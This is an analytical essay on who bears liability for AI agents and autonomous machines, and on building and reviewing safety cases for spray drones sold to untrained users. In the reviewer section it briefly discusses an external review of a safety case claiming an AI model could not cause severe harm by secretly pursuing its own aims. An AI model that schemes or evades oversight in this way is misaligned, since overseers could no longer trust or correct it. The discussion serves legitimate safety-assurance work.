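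The Act applies only to road vehicles, so it would not cover the flower shop's agent, but its division of duties could suit other products. If Parliament passed a similar law for AI agents, an authorised company would be responsible for what the agent did by itself, and the shop owner would be responsible for duties such as keeping the password secret. An agent would be harder to authorise than a car, though, because regulators can compare a car with a careful and competent driver but have no equivalent of the driving test or Highway Code for office work.

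### Makers, users and the cost of accidents

The economic argument for holding makers liable is that they can often prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose 100,000 household robots cause 50 accidents a year, with an average loss of $40,000 per accident, or $20 a year per robot. A better sensor would cost $8 a year per robot and prevent 60% of the accidents. Householders can't fit the sensor themselves, and few would know to ask for it. A maker that has to pay for the accidents will fit it, because it spends $8 to save $12. The price of a robot then rises by $16 a year to cover the sensor and the remaining accidents, but households and their visitors no longer bear the $20 in losses.

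Another argument for holding the maker liable is fairness. Bystanders never agreed to the risk and may not be able to recover much from the user. A smallholder who injures a neighbour's child with a spray drone could lose the farm and still not cover a lifetime of care, whereas a large maker can spread that cost over thousands of sales.

Monitoring would probably suffer little if users didn't have to pay, although the usual objection is that they would be less careful. McGee risked death as well as a lawsuit, and still looked down for a phone. Drivers in month-long studies also became distracted despite the danger to themselves, so the threat of a court case is unlikely to keep a householder watching a mower.

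Liability may have more effect on decisions people make in advance, such as switching off obstacle avoidance or lending someone an account. It therefore makes sense for makers to pay for users' lapses of attention, and for users to pay for dangerous choices they understood. Many choices fall between the two. The shop owner clicked "always allow" on purpose, but probably didn't realise that this covered other shops' orders. The maker could have prevented the loss with a narrower permission, so it should probably bear most of the cost.

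Users also differ in how much risk they create. Suppose accidents with a spray drone cost $0.50 per hour of flying. A smallholder who flies 10 hours a year causes $5 of expected losses, and a contractor who flies 500 hours causes $250. If the maker sells equal numbers to both groups and adds the average cost to the price, each pays $127.50, so the smallholder subsidises the contractor by $122.50. Insurance that each user buys by the hour would be fairer and would give the contractor a reason to fly less or choose a safer drone.

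Business groups worry about the effect of stricter liability on prices and innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief urging the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The worry has some basis, since a manufacturer that had to match its most cautious competitor on every feature would charge more or sell less. Stricter liability could also increase injuries if it led people to keep using older, more dangerous machines. But if juries could never consider a safer design until most of the industry had adopted it, manufacturers could all avoid liability by adopting safer designs slowly.

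The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages in particular, because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the maker behaved, and a maker can behave badly even when a user behaved worse. A stronger objection is that these awards are unpredictable. A maker can budget for accidents that cost $20 per robot, but not for a small chance of a $200 million penalty.

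Open-source developers need different treatment, because someone who gives away an agent in their spare time earns nothing from it to pay claims and can't control who installs it. The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. This is a reasonable compromise, because the company has customers, income and a chance to choose safer defaults. Its weakness is that novices also download free software directly. If a volunteer's agent erased a family's photographs, the family would have no claim against the volunteer under the directive.

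The UK's insurance rule for self-driving cars could be a model for paying victims without first settling who was at fault. If the flower shop had to insure its agent, the supplier could collect $30,000 from the insurer, which could then pursue the maker. An insurer that handled many such claims would notice a dangerous permission setting sooner than a shop owner could, and could charge more to cover agents that had it. But insurers need records of past losses to set a fair premium, and hardly any exist yet for AI agents or household humanoids, so early policies might be expensive or exclude the largest losses.

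## Assembling and reviewing the safety case

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a spray drone to smallholders who have no pilot training and fly about ten days a year. The manufacturer could start from a conventional safety case, which relies on a trained pilot to survey the field, watch the flight and intervene, and then replace the claims that depend on the pilot one at a time.

DJI's *User Manual* (2025) for its Agras T100 spray drone shows how much the conventional argument depends on the pilot. DJI warns that obstacle sensing may not work on power lines. The radar has particular trouble with sloping wires, wires that cross the drone's path at an angle, and poles that lean by more than 10 degrees. DJI therefore recommends marking wires as obstacles when planning the field, keeping the drone in sight, and steering by hand if necessary. A trained pilot may be able to do all of this. Smallholders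 often know where their wires are, but they may not realise that the drone can miss one, and few could steer a heavy drone away from it in time.

### Replacing the pilot claim by claim

The top claim for the new drone might be "The drone is acceptably safe for spraying surveyed fields in daylight and light wind when an adult with no flying training operates it". The maker also has to define "acceptably safe", for example as no more than 0.3 wire strikes per 10,000 flights, with separate limits for hitting people and for spray drift.

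| Claim | With a trained pilot | For a smallholder | Evidence the replacement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map shows every wire | The pilot walks the field and marks the wires | A surveyor from the dealer maps the field, and the drone sprays only where the survey is less than a year old | A second surveyor checks a sample of fields without seeing the first map |
| The drone avoids wires missing from the map | The pilot sees the wire and steers away | Sensors detect the wire and the drone stops | Detection rates for wires that surveyors missed, by thickness, angle, speed and light |
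| The drone does not hit anyone | The pilot clears the field and keeps watch | Sensors detect people and the drone stops | Trials with adult and child dummies, including some crouching in tall crops |
| The wind stays within limits | The pilot measures it | The drone measures it, and refuses to take off or lands | Comparison with a weather mast, including in gusts |
| A fault in flight does not injure anyone | The pilot flies the drone back by hand | The drone lands on ground the surveyor marked as clear, and the owner has one large "land" control | Flights with planted faults, and timed trials of the control with novices |
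| The drone is fit to fly | The pilot inspects it | The drone tests itself before take-off, and the dealer services it every year | Planted defects, such as a cracked propeller or a dirty sensor |
| Nobody gets hurt recovering a crashed drone | The pilot keeps away from wires and calls the electricity company | The drone cuts its motors, and the app warns the owner and shows the number to call | Staged crashes with novices |

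The survey is the most important change because it gives the hardest part of the pilot's job to someone the dealer can train and check. The last claim still depends on the owner, since the maker can't stop anyone from picking up a metal pole. The maker should claim no more for the warning than the staged crashes show.

A claim about sensors has to be specific enough to test. The drone retailer Quadrocopter publishes a specification for a different drone that is a good model. It lists detection of a 21.6-millimetre main line at up to 25 metres a second when the drone faces the wire directly, but only up to 17 metres a second when thinner 12-millimetre lines are also present. An engineer can check those figures, and a reviewer can see what they leave out, such as sloping wires and anything thinner than 12 millimetres.

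### What the user's share is worth

The maker should not simply assume that the user will spot the wires, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose drones head for a wire ten times per 10,000 flights, and their sensors catch 90% of these cases, leaving an average of one. If the maker assumes in the safety case that users will catch 80% of the remaining cases, the expected number of strikes is 0.2. If users actually catch 14%, it is 0.86, over four times as many. For 2,500 drones that each make 200 flights a year, that means 43 strikes a year instead of 10.

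The 14% is roughly the share of dangerous commands that professional testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment. Nobody has measured how often smallholders notice a wire that the sensors miss, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but there is no evidence for the 80% either.

If the dealer's survey prevents eight of the ten conflicts and the sensors catch 90% of the other two, 0.2 strikes remain without any help from the user. But the wires a surveyor misses will often be thin or hidden by trees, and the sensors may also miss those. If the sensors catch only 60%, 0.8 strikes remain, which is hardly better than relying on an inattentive user. The survey would then have to prevent 95% of conflicts to get back to 0.2. This is why the table specifies detection rates for wires that surveyors missed, rather than for wires in general.

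### The reviewer's procedure

A reviewer should try to show that the product is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how harm could happen before reading the developer's analysis, which can bias them, and then compare the two.

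For a product that novices will use, the reviewer can then take five steps:

1. Find every claim that depends on the user.
2. Ask for the evidence behind each one.
3. Look for safeguards that the case counts as independent but that could fail together.
4. Compare the people in the tests with the people who will buy the product.
5. Check what happens if someone resells the product, the maker stops supporting it, or a child uses it.

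Some claims that depend on the user look like claims about the machine. "The drone returns home when its battery is low" depends on the user if the user chose the landing spot and a wire crosses the path to it. A simple way to find such claims is to cross out everything the user does, including during setup, and see which claims lose their support.

The maker's answer may also depend on an organisation that doesn't exist. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a case for an insulin pump and challenges the assumption that people use the pump as its guide describes. Its solution is to define correct use, train the users, and have someone independent audit how they use the pump. A hospital could do this, but nobody audits a smallholder, so a reviewer should not accept the same answer for the drone.

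In the second step, the reviewer has to read the evidence itself, because its label may make it sound stronger than it is. DeepMind's case claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples" in support. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked examples behind the claim, and they found cases that contradicted it. In 2012, for instance, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. If the drone's maker cites "field experience" as evidence that owners notice wires, the reviewer should ask how many owners, which wires, and how many they missed. If the maker can't answer, the safety case should not credit owners with noticing wires.

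The T100 illustrates how safeguards can fail together. Where the satellite signal is weak, it switches to a mode in which it can't hold its position or automatically avoid obstacles. If the smallholder's drone had the same design, a weak signal would disable both the automatic stop and the wire map, which is useless to a drone that doesn't know where it is. Multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates would then greatly understate the risk of both failing at once.

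Test results can also share a weakness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case in which one open doubt is that two claims rest on the same test method. Similarly, if the maker tests the drone's camera and radar on a course with only thick, level wires, both will seem better than they are.

For the fourth step, the reviewer needs to know how the maker found its test users. A dealer's customer list, for example, will include too many people who already own a drone. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone dropped out during setup and whether the maker retested users after a winter without flying.

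The fifth step can undo safeguards that worked for the first owner. A buyer of a second-hand drone may inherit a map of somebody else's fields and settings they don't know about. The T100 has a silent mode that turns off voice prompts and alerts, including low-battery alerts, so a reviewer should check whether such a setting stays on after the drone is sold. If the maker closes down, the surveys will expire and the drone will stop spraying. Stopping is safe, but it gives owners a strong reason to look for a pirated app, so the maker should arrange for other firms to do the surveys.

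DJI's safety guidelines for an older drone, *Руководство по технике безопасности* (2020), describe it as "not a toy" and unsuitable for anyone under 18. A reviewer should treat this as a warning, which won't stop a 12-year-old who has watched a parent fly the drone. A code on the controller would stop more children if parents keep it secret.

The DeepMind review took about four person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, the same effort would cost the drone's maker $60,000, or $24 for each of 2,500 drones. Reviewers can save time by first checking that a case has the basics, such as a definition of the harm it covers, and sending it back if it doesn't.

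### Criticisms of safety cases

A safety case can also make people less careful. On September 2, 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official Nimrod Review (2009) in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

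*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, and nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The maker of a popular drone could easily assume the same of it.

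Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that the organisation responsible write them itself, and that front-line staff have a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe.

This advice needs some adapting for consumer products. The armed forces both operated the Nimrod and employed the people who died in it, so bringing the work in-house gave it to an organisation whose own people were at risk. A drone maker that writes its own safety case wants to sell drones, and its staff will rarely be in the fields where they fly. It therefore needs outside reviewers, and smallholders should help to write the list of hazards.

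Another criticism is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe, and anyone writing such an argument will be tempted to collect only favourable evidence. Leveson thinks the aim of certification should be to show that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible to produce.

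One reply is to put the opposing argument into the case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by safety engineers from several industries, proposes that a case cover both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. The group thinks that looking only for danger would create a bias of its own. Hawkins has the writers challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it, and record the challenges they answered. This should catch problems while the design is still easy to change, but writers who overlooked something as designers will probably overlook it again as critics.

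Leveson (2014) also argued, on an engineers' mailing list, that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. This is a good argument for standard tests. If a standards body chose the wires for the detection trial, the maker could not pick easy ones. But a fixed list of tests covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and a new product may have others. Standard tests and safety cases work well together, because the tests can supply evidence for some of the claims in the case.

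Critics also object that nobody has shown that safety cases make anything safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work on safety cases, agree in *Safety Cases* that the evidence is poor. They point out that most other safety methods have the same problem, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances. Until someone answers that, a maker has reason to spend money on trials and better sensors first, and to keep the safety case short.

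Safety cases can also go out of date. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) suggest attaching an indicator to each claim about a self-driving vehicle to show when the claim stops being true. If a claim does, the company may have to ground the fleet while it finds the cause. In an article for KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, two Fraunhofer researchers similarly argue that the writer should state assumptions explicitly, such as that the user has experience, so that the system can check some of them during use. Drones could report, for example, how many owners fly after months without practice. Farmers could lose a crop if the maker grounded every drone in the spraying season, so it should plan narrower responses, such as suspending flights only in fields with wires.

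*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists another criticism, that safety cases need a regulatory culture to be worthwhile. This is a serious problem for consumer products, because often no regulator will ask to read the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing as much of a case as possible and showing the confidential parts to trusted reviewers. A maker could do this voluntarily, or a large retailer or insurer could require it.

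### Choosing whether and how to sell

Suppose the trials show that the sensors catch only 60% of the wires that surveyors miss. The drone would then hit 0.8 wires per 10,000 flights, which is above the limit of 0.3. The SCSC group argues that a well-supported case with an unwelcome conclusion is still successful, because the people in charge learn that the system isn't ready. The maker should not respond by raising the limit or finding a more generous estimate of the owner's eyesight.

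The maker could improve the sensors or sell only to trained users. If trained pilots caught 80% of the remaining wires, 0.16 strikes would be left and the drone would pass. If they caught 50%, 0.4 would be left and it would fail, so the maker has to test pilots on these difficult wires too. Restricting sales also works only if the drone can identify the pilot. Someone who flies ten days a year will lose some skill between seasons, so the drone should require a short practice test after a long gap.

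It may be better to offer such customers spraying as a service. A contractor's pilots fly all season, and the firm can test them and replace those who do badly. The service may also be cheaper than owning a drone. In an invented example, a smallholder sprays five hectares four times a year, and a contractor charges $25 a hectare, or $500 a year. A $10,000 drone that lasts five years costs $2,000 a year before repairs. However, every farm may need spraying in the same week. The contractor also doesn't know the land, so the farmer should walk the field with the crew before the first flight.

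US rules may make services easier to run. Under the proposed Part 108 rule, rural agricultural work would need only a permit, with lighter oversight than riskier operations, and the operator would train its own staff under an FAA-approved programme (Jones, 2026, *Part 108 Briefing*). In May 2026, the FAA also revised how it certifies agricultural drone operators under the existing rules, after judging their work lower risk than other certificated operations (*Title 14 CFR Part 137 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Certification*). That judgement concerns operators who need a certificate, so a maker can't use it as evidence about untrained owners.

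The maker of an AI agent has similar options. An agent that pays bills might be too risky to sell to a novice but acceptable if an accountant runs it for clients, as long as tests show that the accountant catches its mistakes.

Sometimes a product's benefits can justify a risk above the usual limit. The SCSC group gives the example of small Scottish airports that close at night, where a system switches on the runway lights remotely for medical flights. A fault in the system could cause a crash, but the operator got approval because the system should prevent more deaths than it causes. A spray drone also has benefits, since many smallholders would otherwise carry a tank of pesticide on their backs, but the smallholder gets most of them while passers-by share the danger. The maker should therefore assess the risk to bystanders separately, and not offset it against the smallholder's benefits.

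The maker should not release the drone, even as a service, if a severe hazard remains with a trained crew or if it can't get the evidence without endangering people. For example, the sensors might fail to detect a child crouching in tall maize. A crew could post someone at every path into the field, which a smallholder working alone can't do, so a service run by a crew might still be acceptable. If children could also get in unseen between the paths, the maker should set operating limits that exclude tall crops and enforce them in the survey. If it can't enforce them, it should keep the drone off the market until a sensor can detect a child in tall crops.
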